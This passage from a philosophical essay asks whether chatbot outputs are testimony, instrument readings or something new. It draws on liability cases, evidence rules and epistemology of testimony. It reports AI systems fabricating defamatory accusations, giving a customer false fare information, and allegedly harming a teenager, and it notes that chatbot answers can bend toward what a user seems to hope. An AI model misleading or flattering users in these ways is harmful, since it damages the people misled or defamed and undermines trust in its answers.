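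The most useful comment compares two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The other is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. The number would be worth just as much if a model had produced it, but the accounts would be worth nothing, because their readers depend on somebody having been there. Karl's question about rice falls between the two, because he can't verify the answer as he could the number, but he doesn't need an eyewitness either.

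### Possible speakers

Benson-Tilsen thinks a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one". If he is wrong, the sentence has a speaker, and there are several candidates.

If the model is a conduit, the people who wrote its training text are the natural candidates to answer for its false statements. Wikipedia may be a precedent, since strangers write it together and often no single person is responsible for a whole entry. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen had argued that a group can sometimes testify in its own right, when its statement is not simply the testimony of some or all of its members, and in a 2009 article she asked whether the Wikipedia community does this. The case is strongest for entries that editors have argued over, revised under common rules and settled on, because a reader who finds a mistake can take it up with them. The writers of a model's training text never agreed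 to produce a joint answer, can't revise it, and mostly don't know that they contributed. If a chatbot wrongly says Karl's rice is safe, he has no complaint against thousands of food writers, many of whom wrote the opposite.

The developer is a better candidate to answer for the statement. It chose the training text, fine-tuned the model and can change how the model answers. But nobody at the company has considered the sentence about Karl's rice. A developer could vouch for a chatbot as a manufacturer vouches for a thermometer, by promising a certain overall accuracy. Many developers instead warn that answers may be wrong and that users should check them. On the assurance view, such a warning withdraws the assurance, much as "don't quote me on that" does between people.

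A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers on its website is in a different position. Philosophers who study how groups speak discuss proxies, such as press secretaries. A press secretary's statements count as the government's because the government has authorized her to speak for it, even if no minister has heard a particular sentence before. She understands her role, and a chatbot may not, but her statements bind the government because it authorized her. A company can give a chatbot much the same role.

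In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's false statement. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The answer was that he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page that contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. He found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars for negligent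 misrepresentation. The tribunal treated the output as the company's own speech, and its reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot worked.

The speaker may also be the person who passes the text on. If Ines copies a chatbot's answer into her kitchen's safety manual and signs it, she has asserted it to her colleagues. Scientific journals have adopted this rule. After several papers listed ChatGPT as an author, *Nature* and *Science* prohibited the practice in January 2023. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors followed in May, reasoning that a chatbot cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The human authors therefore answer for every sentence, including those a model drafted. Journals treat the output as a tool's product that becomes speech when an author signs it. Sparrow and Flenady's account fits this practice well, since a paper's claims,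 unlike a thermometer reading, need someone to defend them.

### Defamation

In a defamation case, the person harmed is usually neither the user nor the company, so courts can't let those two decide who was speaking. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's summary of the complaint in an unrelated lawsuit. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary, produced for a journalist named Fred Riehl, falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes OpenAI's suggestion that its outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really count as statements of fact.

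*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds for the Georgia court's May 2025 ruling in favor of OpenAI. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output to state actual facts about Walters, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had not shown any damages he could recover. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had seen repeated warnings about errors. ChatGPT's output also included a notice that it could not open the link he had provided. Riehl found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

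The court's ruling on meaning concerned a reader who had been warned and did not believe what he read, so the court did not need OpenAI's general claim about probabilistic outputs. For such a reader, it treated the output like a reading from a device known to be defective. To decide whether OpenAI was at fault, it asked how much care the company had taken, as a court might in a case about a product. The ruling is awkward for developers, because warning more plainly that a chatbot is unreliable makes a company safer from suits like this one but gives people less reason to use the chatbot for facts.

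A year later, in LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court ruled against Google over an AI Overview, the machine-written summary shown above its search results. The summary appeared in a search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. It wrongly linked two related publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps. Google argued that the claims were not its own because its search engine only displayed other people's information automatically. The court rejected this defence and barred Google from repeating most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

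PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) summarizes the reasons: Google's system words the summaries itself, some of their claims appear in none of the sources, and people harmed by such falsehoods would have no legal remedy if the rules for ordinary search results applied. The second reason is strong evidence against the conduit view of this particular answer, because no one had written the accusation that Google was supposedly passing on. The third is a reason to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't show who made the statement.

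The Munich ruling conflicts with *Walters* less than the outcomes suggest. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court found the summary read as a complete answer and carried no visible warning, so it rejected the argument that users should have checked. The publishers also wanted an injunction, which German law grants without proof of fault.

Google appealed to free expression. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes the court's response, which called an AI's opinion "the result of an algorithm" and said that it does not express a conviction that anyone has formed. The court regarded the service as mainly a business activity. Google therefore has to answer for the summary as its own speech but gets little of the protection that speech usually has, which makes the summary look more like a product. A company can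 evidently be legally responsible as a speaker for a sentence that nobody believed or even read before it appeared.

Google has announced an appeal. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted that companies can be liable for AI output, on grounds ranging from unfair competition to personality rights. The Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging, though so far the courts agree more on who is liable than on the legal grounds.

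The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in the United States over false statements by its AI tools. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have the case ended. The suit involves "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory that the chatbot's own output helps prove actual malice. Starbuck wants to hold Google responsible for the chatbot's false statements while using the chatbot as a kind of witness against Google. These positions are consistent, because a source can be wrong on one subject and right on another, but he would need some reason to think the chatbot has good information about what Google knew.

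Other American plaintiffs avoid the question of who is speaking by suing over a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in May 2025. She declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Product liability fits claims about harmful design better than claims about a single false sentence about a stranger.

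### Chatbots as evidence in court

Courts also have to decide whether a jury may hear what a chatbot said. The American hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating an out-of-court statement to prove that it is true, and it defines a statement as a *person's* assertion. In 2015 a federal appeals court treated a map marker that Google Earth had placed automatically like an instrument reading, and held that it was not hearsay because a program had generated it.

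The same definition has a strange result for chatbots. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose proposal appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. If a neighbour had reached that conclusion, the hearsay rule would generally keep the officer from repeating it. Bellin wants to extend the definition to AI statements, so that the law treats them as speech for this purpose. Many would still be admissible, because the hearsay rules already have ways to separate statements a jury should hear from those it should not.

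The federal committee that drafts evidence rules thought AI evidence raised problems more like those of expert witnesses than those of hearsay. A judge must find an expert's methods reliable before the jury hears the testimony. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the law's remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A person can type further questions into a chatbot, but its answers are not under oath and need not reveal how it reached its first answer.

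Its proposed Rule 707 would have applied those standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same evidence would be expert testimony coming from a witness. The original version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, exempted "basic scientific instruments", so a thermometer reading would not have had to meet the standards. In Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a lawyer objected that AI outputs are not testimony and express no human opinion. That may be true, but the rule would have applied the reliability test for expert witnesses to AI outputs without requiring them to be testimony.

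After the public comments, the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" specifically. The revised rule treats AI output mainly like an instrument reading. Anyone offering it as evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional cases good validation tests and studies showing a low error rate could be enough. The committee also borrowed from the rules for speech. Its draft note suggests that an opponent might attack the output by pointing to the system's earlier inconsistent answers, as lawyers do with a human speaker who is absent from court.

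The rule is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI rules. Meanwhile, a lawyer who wants to discredit a chatbot's verdict before a jury can present evidence of how often such verdicts are wrong, although she cannot put the chatbot under oath.

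## Can people learn from a source that does not know?

A jury can weigh a chatbot's verdict by its error rate without asking whether the chatbot knows anything. Many philosophers of testimony think a hearer can't ignore whether a source knows what it says. On the transmission view, testimony only passes knowledge along, as people in a bucket chain pass water, so a hearer can't gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it.

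Baggio states the view as a principle in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*. If Karl believes that his rice is unsafe solely because Ines told him so, and he knows that it is unsafe, then necessarily Ines knows it too. The word "solely" excludes cases where Karl has other evidence, such as the smell. A weaker version, the first-link principle, requires only that the first person in a chain of testimony know. If Ines heard about the rice from a colleague, who heard about it from a food scientist, only the scientist has to know that it is unsafe.

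If knowledge requires belief and models have no beliefs, a model knows nothing. (Cappelen and Dever would deny that models have no beliefs.) Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that the transmission view then rules out all knowledge from machines, and finds this unacceptable. This objection seems a little hasty, because the transmission view applies only to testimony, so it threatens Karl's knowledge only if he is taking the chatbot's word for it. Someone who denies that chatbots testify can accept the view and still allow Karl to learn from a chatbot as he learns from a thermometer.

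### The creationist teacher and the consistent liar

Jennifer Lackey argues against the transmission view with two stories in *Learning from Words* (2008). In one, Stella is a creationist schoolteacher who thinks the theory of evolution is false. She thinks she has a duty to teach the accepted science, so she reads up on it and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it. Her pupils believe it because she said so, and they now seem to know it.

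In a stranger case, a brain lesion makes Bertha lie about the animals she sees. A surgeon finds the lesion, but instead of removing it he makes another that causes her to misperceive animals in a matching way. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse, then lies and says she saw a deer. Her reports are nearly always true, although her beliefs about the animals are nearly always false. Lackey concludes that a neighbour who hears Bertha's report can come to know about the deer, and that his knowledge depends on the reliability of her statements, not on her beliefs.

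A defender of the transmission view can reply that the pupils' knowledge comes from the biologists behind the lesson, and that Stella is only a conduit for it. The first-link principle then survives, because the biologists have that knowledge.

Baggio repeats two answers that Lackey gives to this. The first is that the pupils would still learn from the teaching materials if another creationist had written them. But the defender can then point to the scientists whose results that author copied. The second is that everyone would credit Stella with helping her pupils to learn if she did believe in evolution, so denying her the credit merely because she lacks the belief assumes the point at issue. But a teacher who believes the textbook may also be passing on knowledge that began with someone else, and people can credit her with helping without thinking that the knowledge began with her.

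Bertha's case is harder to explain away. Nobody told her about the deer, so the chain of testimony starts with her, and she doesn't know. The surgeon knows that her reports are reliable, but he has never seen this deer. A defender therefore has to say either that the neighbour doesn't know about it or that he doesn't learn about it by testimony. The first option has some support, because the neighbour wrongly assumes that Bertha sees properly and says what she believes. He could drop these assumptions if he had found over the years that her reports were right, but then he would be relying on her much as he relies on a thermometer. The story gives good reason to think that people can learn from Bertha, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so by taking her word.

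If a chatbot takes Stella's place, the defence of the transmission view becomes the conduit view. Karl's knowledge about rice comes from the scientists who studied it, and the chatbot only passes it on. This explains how he could learn from something that believes nothing, but only if someone at the start of the chain knew what he learns. The Google summary in the Munich case contained accusations that appeared in none of its sources, so there was no one at the start of the chain. A model could also produce a true sentence that appears in none of its sources, and a user who saw only the sentence could not tell whether anyone had ever known it to be true.

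Freiman rejects the idea that the writers of the training text jointly testify through a chatbot, because they never intended to. That is a good reason to deny that they are speaking to Karl, but his knowledge could still come from them, just as he could learn from the note on Ines's calendar, which she wrote only for herself.

### Counter-closure

The transmission principle belongs to a family that philosophers call counter-closure principles. Under ordinary closure principles, someone who knows one thing and competently deduces another from it knows the second thing too. Counter-closure goes from conclusion to premise, so if a person knows a conclusion solely because she competently inferred it from a premise, she also knows the premise. Counter-closure and the transmission principle both express the idea that knowledge can't come from something that was not known.

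The best-known counterexample involves a watch. A man with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at his expensive watch and reasons that it is exactly 2:58, so he is not late. It is actually 2:57, but he surely knows that he isn't late, even though he inferred it from something false. In a similar-looking case, a student sees her classmate Nogot driving a Ford that he says is his, and she concludes that someone in her class owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but another classmate, Havit, does, so her conclusion is true by luck and isn't knowledge.

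Baggio explains the difference by asking what each person could still reason from after learning of the error. The man could reach the same conclusion from "it is about 2:58," but the student would have nothing to reason from.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann defend counter-closure by arguing that people in such cases have knowledge despite the false belief rather than because of it. Baggio's objection to replies of this kind is that the man would reason from the exact time if his watch were right, and it would be odd if a one-minute error changed how he reasons. Defenders of counter-closure could answer that the approximate time supports his conclusion whether or not the watch is right.

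Karl can use Baggio's test without settling that dispute. Suppose a chatbot tells him that cooked rice keeps for exactly four days in a refrigerator, when the right figure is three. He concludes that a week is too long. The figure is wrong, but "a few days" would have supported the same conclusion. Now suppose the chatbot falsely tells him that the manufacturer has recalled his brand of rice, and he concludes that his rice is bad. Even if he happens to be right, he is in the student's position. Whether a false detail prevents him from learning therefore depends on whether a nearby truth could replace it.

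The main AI example in Baggio's paper is an imaginary medical system called HealthBot-X. A man named Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no doctor has found the cause. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into the system. It suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors come to believe the diagnosis solely on the basis of the output and later confirm it. Baggio argues that the case has the same structure as Stella's, since people gain knowledge or understanding from a source that has none.

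Tom's case contradicts the transmission principle only if, at some point, the doctors know what is wrong with him solely because of the system. Before the test they have a promising hypothesis, but it is doubtful that they know the diagnosis. Once they do know it, that is partly because of the test. Baggio replies that the doctors gain a basic understanding from the system and a fuller one from the test. But a suggestion can be worth testing before anyone understands or knows that it is right. Baggio also uses a better example, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, which finds things no person knew.

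A simpler case would be a system that had been right in nearly all of its earlier diagnoses of the disease, so that doctors could reasonably accept a new one without a test. They would then be relying on its record as well as its output, and it is unclear whether the transmission principle would still apply. Baggio recognizes that, for reductionists about testimony, hearers always rely partly on reasons to think the source is reliable. He suggests ignoring such background beliefs when applying the principle, and says that if reductionists can't accept this, it counts against reductionism.

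For chatbots, however, the reductionist description seems right, and it resolves most of the puzzle. Karl can infer that his rice is unsafe from the chatbot's answer and its good record on food safety, much as a listener can infer something from the squawks of Brandom's parrot. His inference satisfies counter-closure as long as he knows his premises, whether or not the chatbot knows anything. Knowing that the record is good enough is the difficult part, as it is for people who use instruments.

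### Instruments, experts and opaque models

The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable in the circumstances and the user has some basis for assuming that it is. She might have seen it give good results many times, or other people might have told her that it works. As Freiman explains, Sosa doesn't demand such a basis for the senses, which he calls "a gift of natural evolution". He also thinks that testimony depends on instruments, because people have no direct access to each other's minds and must use language to learn what others think.

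Sanford Goldberg draws the line between instruments and testifiers differently. For him, a testifier is someone whom others can judge as rational or irrational, responsible or irresponsible. Freiman quotes him as saying that if a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the machine, "but not the computer itself". This distinction affects what counts as evidence. Ines's carefulness carries over to foods that Karl has never asked her about, but a thermometer's accuracy doesn't show how well it would measure humidity.

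Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks which of these models fits scientists' reliance on deep learning, the technique behind language models. He means systems that predict and classify, not chatbots. He assumes scientists can be justified in relying on these systems and argues that nobody has yet explained why.

Duede argues that a record of correct results is not enough. Developers test a system on data kept out of its training, but systems with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use. Rare events also occur more often in many real settings than a limited test would suggest.

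Scientists have other reasons to rely on instruments. Some instruments use a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas sets off an electrical charge whenever the conditions are right. Users don't need to understand the process. Galileo improved his telescopes before anyone could properly explain refraction. Once tests had shown where such an instrument worked, scientists could rely on the physical process to keep it working there. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on principles scientists understand. Scientists can write down every calculation in a deep learning system, but they can't say what principle the calculations follow or where it stops applying.

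Duede argues that trust in experts is not a better model. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it, but this is reasonable only because someone can evaluate the proof. Even if a deep learning system has reasons for its outputs, nobody can inspect them. Duede concludes that trust in these systems is neither trust in an instrument nor trust in an expert, and he expects experiments on the systems to provide a new kind of justification. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, Koskinen is more pessimistic and describes scientists' reliance on AI as blind.

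The argument about experts applies less well to current chatbots, which can give reasons for their answers. If a chatbot shows Karl a food agency's page, or gives a mathematician a proof that a computer can check, the user can evaluate the reasons without knowing how the model arrived at them. The argument still applies to answers given without reasons. Galileo's telescopes show that people can reasonably rely on an instrument they don't understand. The regularity of the physics made up for their lack of understanding, but it is not obvious what would make up for it with a language model.

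DuVall (2026) concludes in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that models can be credible experts in limited circumstances, but not credible ordinary testifiers. This surprising conclusion makes more sense given that people check experts for evidence of competence in one field, and a model can supply some. By contrast, much everyday trust in speakers involves no checking.

### Where a chatbot differs from a thermometer

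Karl calibrated the old thermometer from his cellar by testing it in melting ice and boiling water. From readings at a few points he can infer a lot about the readings in between, because the liquid expands steadily as it warms. A chatbot that is right about rice and chicken may still be wrong about lentils. People can calibrate a chatbot by asking it many questions from one field and checking the answers, but this gives them only its average accuracy on questions of that sort. Karl still has to decide whether his own question is of that sort, and the developer may have changed the model since the test.

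A thermometer also has a fixed range of outputs. It gives only temperatures, so Karl knows in advance what it measures, and if it reads 60°C inside his refrigerator, he knows it is broken. A chatbot has no such range to check its answers against. If Karl asks about an obscure mould that hardly appears in the training text, the answer may sound just like the answer about rice, and he would notice a problem only if he already knew a good deal about mould.

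Natural language matters less than it seems to, though Freiman takes it to be what sets chatbots apart from instruments. A refrigerator that can display "Door open" is plainly an instrument. Its engineers chose those words and decided what state of the door would make them appear. Nobody made such a decision for the sentences a chatbot composes. Chatbots are hard to treat as instruments because they produce so many new outputs, and this would still be true if the outputs were numbers.

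The most serious difference may be sensitivity to phrasing. A thermometer gives the same reading whatever its owner hopes. If Karl asks a chatbot whether week-old rice is safe, and then asks again after mentioning that his grandmother always ate it and lived to 95, he may get two different answers. People are also open to suggestion, which is why courts restrict leading questions. Karl can't test how suggestible Ines is by asking her the same question in 30 versions, but Iizuka observes that users can do this with a chatbot, without rudeness, and can share what they find with millions of others who use the same system. An answer that changes when only the tone of the question has changed deserves little confidence. An answer that stays the same is somewhat reassuring, though the model may be repeating a mistake.

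### New categories for chatbot answers

Since neither testimony nor instruments seem to fit, several philosophers have proposed alternatives. The least ambitious is Freiman's category of technology-based beliefs, which lets us discuss what a chatbot's sentence means without treating the chatbot as a person. But Iizuka points out that Freiman doesn't say when such a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge, so Karl can classify his belief about the rice correctly and still not know whether to hold it.

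Freiman's later notion of "AI-testimony" has more structure. Freiman sets three conditions:

1. The output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it.
2. An AI system generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
3. The user experiences the output much as she would experience a person's testimony.

The last condition is a matter of degree, since a talking robot resembles a human speaker more than a text message does. The second condition helps distinguish models from plain conduits, because no person thought of the words in a chatbot's answer about rice and sent them. When a phone reads out a message from Freiman's brother, the testimony is his because he did both, however complicated the electronics are.

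Bell shows that the same condition can exclude too much. A student has several chatbots write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. Her professor realizes she didn't write it but learns something about Soviet media from the essay. This looks like a central case of what Freiman wants to study, but the condition excludes it because a person was directly involved.

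A more serious problem is that Freiman says the three conditions, together with the truth of the proposition, are enough for a person to gain knowledge. The definition does not require the system to be reliable or the user to have any reason to believe it. If a chatbot made up its answer about the rice and happened to be right, Karl would count as knowing. It seems better to read the conditions as describing a channel, and to ask separately when people gain knowledge through it.

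Iizuka shifts attention from the source to the user. Someone who takes an output at face value regards the source as a testifier, while someone who works out something else from the output regards the source as an instrument. For example, someone who has set his clock ten minutes fast believes that it is about 1:45 when the clock shows 1:55. Iizuka argues from such cases that an instrument needs stability more than truth. Its output has to vary with the world in a consistent way, and the user has to know how to read it. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless.

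We can read people in this way too. Iizuka imagines a visitor who sees every colour reversed and says the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him can conclude that the sky is blue. Iizuka also noticed that when ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered the technical term "defeat" with words for losing a fight or a lawsuit. A translator who knew this habit could replace the wrong word and keep the rest. This proposal explains better than the others how someone can learn from outputs she knows to be wrong.

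For answers that people do take at face value, Iizuka offers a small calculation. Let *a* be the proportion of a chatbot's answers that are true, and *b* the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The proportion of true answers among those she accepts is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 60 of a chatbot's 100 answers are true, and a user correctly judges 90 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones, she accepts 54 true answers and 4 false ones. About 93 percent of her new beliefs are true, although the chatbot is right only 60 percent of the time.

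The result depends heavily on the assumption that she is as good at spotting falsehoods as at recognizing truths. Suppose false answers sound nearly as convincing as true ones, so she accepts 90 percent of the true answers and 80 percent of the false ones. She then believes 54 truths and 32 falsehoods, and only 63 percent of her new beliefs are true. Iizuka acknowledges that people may be poor at filtering machine output, partly because they mistake it for human speech. People are also likely to filter worst on the subjects they know least about, and they often ask about those subjects.

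Whether someone takes words at face value is also weak evidence of whether they regard the source as a speaker. Karl can believe that it is 9°C in his refrigerator because the display reads "9°C", without regarding the thermometer as a speaker. And if a friend always exaggerates, he can discount her stories and still think of her as telling him things. Iizuka's distinction is between two ways of forming a belief from words, and people use both with speakers and with devices.

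Bell would rather reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers than rename their outputs. He adapts his conditions for a good analogy from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The person and the machine must share observable features. In the person, those features must cause or ground the property one wants to infer, and no known difference may break this connection in the machine. Bell thinks the method works well for questions about the roles AI systems play, such as how to choose between two systems that disagree, but less well for questions about what goes on inside them.

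Unlike a new name, this approach lets us work out when an argument about people also applies to machines. We can use it to test Baggio's claim that Stella and HealthBot-X are alike in every way that matters. Stella can teach what she doesn't believe because she knows what biologists say and intends to report it accurately. A chatbot that summarizes a food agency's page it has just retrieved has something in common with her, whether or not it knows or intends anything, because its answer depends on the page and would probably change if the page did.

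A chatbot that answers from its training alone has no page to follow, so it is closer to Bertha. Her statements are true because of an arrangement in her brain that the neighbour knows nothing about. He can learn about deer from her as long as that arrangement doesn't change. To find out whether it has changed, he could check her reports for a while or ask the surgeon.

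## What does it mean to call a model's words derivative?

When a chatbot answers Karl from its training alone, human writing has done most of the work of shaping the answer. People who regard the chatbot as a conduit often express this by calling its words derivative. At least four different claims go by that name:

1. **Meaning.** The words mean something only because they descend from words that people meant.
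2. **Origin.** Human text caused the model to say this and not something else.
3. **Evidence.** The answer gives Karl no more evidence than the writing behind it already gave.
4. **Standing.** The model is not a party to the exchange in its own right, so nobody can hold it to what it says.

Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. Suppose Ines inspects Karl's rice, finds it slimy, and sticks a printed label on the box that reads "DISCARD". A press printed the word, and the word has meaning only because somebody at the label company once wrote it. Only that meaning is derivative, because Ines based the verdict on her inspection rather than on a text, the verdict gives Karl new evidence, and she answers for it.

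Or suppose a leaflet about rice prompts Ines to have the hospital laboratory test leftovers for a month, and she then tells Karl, in her own words, that the leaflet was right. Human text caused her to say so, but she means what she says, takes responsibility for it, and has a month of test results to support it. If she instead looks at the thermometer that Karl has just read and tells him "nine degrees", no text led her to say it and she is fully responsible for it, but she gives him no new evidence unless he might have misread the thermometer. When a two-year-old touches a radiator and shouts "hot!", she means it, she learned it from the radiator, and her parents learn something new, but nobody would hold her responsible for the claim.

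People who argue that a model is only a conduit tend to establish one of these claims and then conclude another. The claim about evidence matters most to Karl. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) makes a claim of this sort, that models "reliably transmit information whose reflective basis has been established in advance". That may be true of the answer about rice, but it doesn't follow from the fact that the model learned from people.

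### Models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that language models belong with libraries and printing presses, not with minds. Shalizi (2025), who calls this view "Gopnikism", defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing and sound recording did. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also compares models with markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which a shopper can use without understanding how anyone made the goods. A model similarly compresses a huge body of writing into something people can question, and loses much of the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell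 and Shalizi) adds that researchers with access to the model and its training text can trace outputs back to individual authors.

Farrell and colleagues contrast cultural technologies with intelligent agents, which perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. The technologies pass on and reorganize what such agents come up with, and would have no material without them.

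The comparison supports the claim about origin but counts against the claim about evidence, because a cultural technology can be more than a conduit. If frost destroys much of a coffee harvest, the price rises, and a café owner on another continent learns that coffee is scarce. People's decisions produce the price, but perhaps no single trader knows how large the shortage is. Farrell and colleagues think models could similarly find patterns "invisible to any particular human".

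Their contrast between large models and agents holds up less well. They wrote in 2025 that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", but developers now also run models as agents that execute programs, read the results and adjust what they do next. A defender can reply that only the model is a cultural technology and that the agent is the larger system around it, though that larger system may be what answers Karl.

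### From the photocopier to the language model

A photocopy derives its meaning from the original, but chatbots routinely produce sentences that nobody has written before, and it is not obvious how a new sentence could derive its meaning from earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) work out an answer for the cultural-technology view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Their version of the view, "bibliotechnism", holds that models are cultural technologies and, going beyond Gopnik, that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

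In Lederman and Mahowald's terms, the word "Shakespeare" has basic meaning when a biographer writes it and derivative meaning in the 423rd printed copy of her book. They stipulate that only agents, meaning things with beliefs, desires and intentions, can produce words with basic meaning. So if models are not agents, their words are derivative or meaningless by definition. It is therefore circular to argue that a model is not an agent because its words are derivative, since one would have to know whether it is an agent before classifying its words.

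The defence begins with an example in which a page of the biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. Nobody intended to make the copy, but the name on it still refers to the poet, because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote.

Suppose a program copies out single words picked at random from a large body of text. Each word keeps its meaning, just as a photocopied word does, but the resulting strings are nearly always gibberish. Very rarely, the program will produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that even this string means nothing as a whole, because nothing in how it was produced connects the words to one another. In that respect, it is like the same shapes blown into sand by the wind.

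A slightly more complex program takes a sentence that someone has written and replaces each name in it with a random name from its data. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has thought it before, but it is meaningful. The name and the rest of the sentence have separate histories, and the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure that joins them.

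Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough test of whether a system inherits a property from its data. The output would reliably have the property if the data had it, and would reliably lack it if the data did not. The name-swapping program passes this test for grammatical structure. The random sampler fails because it turns grammatical text into gibberish.

A full language model's output needs more than grammar to be meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. One proposal is to appeal instead to intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, while a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. On this account, the words in a chatbot's new sentence about rice inherit their meanings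 from human uses of those words, and they form a meaningful whole because the human sentences the model was trained on were intelligible.

Other philosophers trace the meaning of a model's words to their history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the strings in the training text have natural histories, which may be enough for a model's words to refer to things. Steffen Koch reaches a similar conclusion in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025). Against Koch, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses human posts only as data about which words follow which. Someone could count the word "and" in philosophy books without the count inheriting any philosophy. Lederman and Mahowald have a good answer. A photocopier preserves words even though it responds only to patches of light and dark, so what matters is which features survive the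 process, rather than which ones the machinery responds to directly.

The test is weak, though, because it covers only intelligibility. The name-swapping program would fail a similar test for truth, since it turned a true sentence about Shakespeare into a false one about Plato. A language model would do better, but how much better depends on the subject. Lederman and Mahowald say explicitly that an intelligible sentence can be false. Their defence explains how the chatbot's sentence about rice can mean that the rice is unsafe, but it doesn't settle whether the sentence is any evidence that the rice is unsafe.

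### Names for new things

Invented names are a problem for this defence. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name without revealing who it was. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew paranoid, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if nobody had called him that in the training text, the name can't have inherited its reference from there. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. The problem is harder if a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, because those parts did not exist before. They expected models to be able to do this but reported no test.

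Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, have since shown models coining signs on a larger scale. They invented a cube-shaped alien, the Veyru, that needs emergency treatment. One model is given the symptoms and another the treatment instructions, and each character they send uses up a second of the available time. Between rounds, some pairs could discuss how to communicate better, with no time deducted. Under a tight time limit, pairs of strong models that could do this often replaced English with codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

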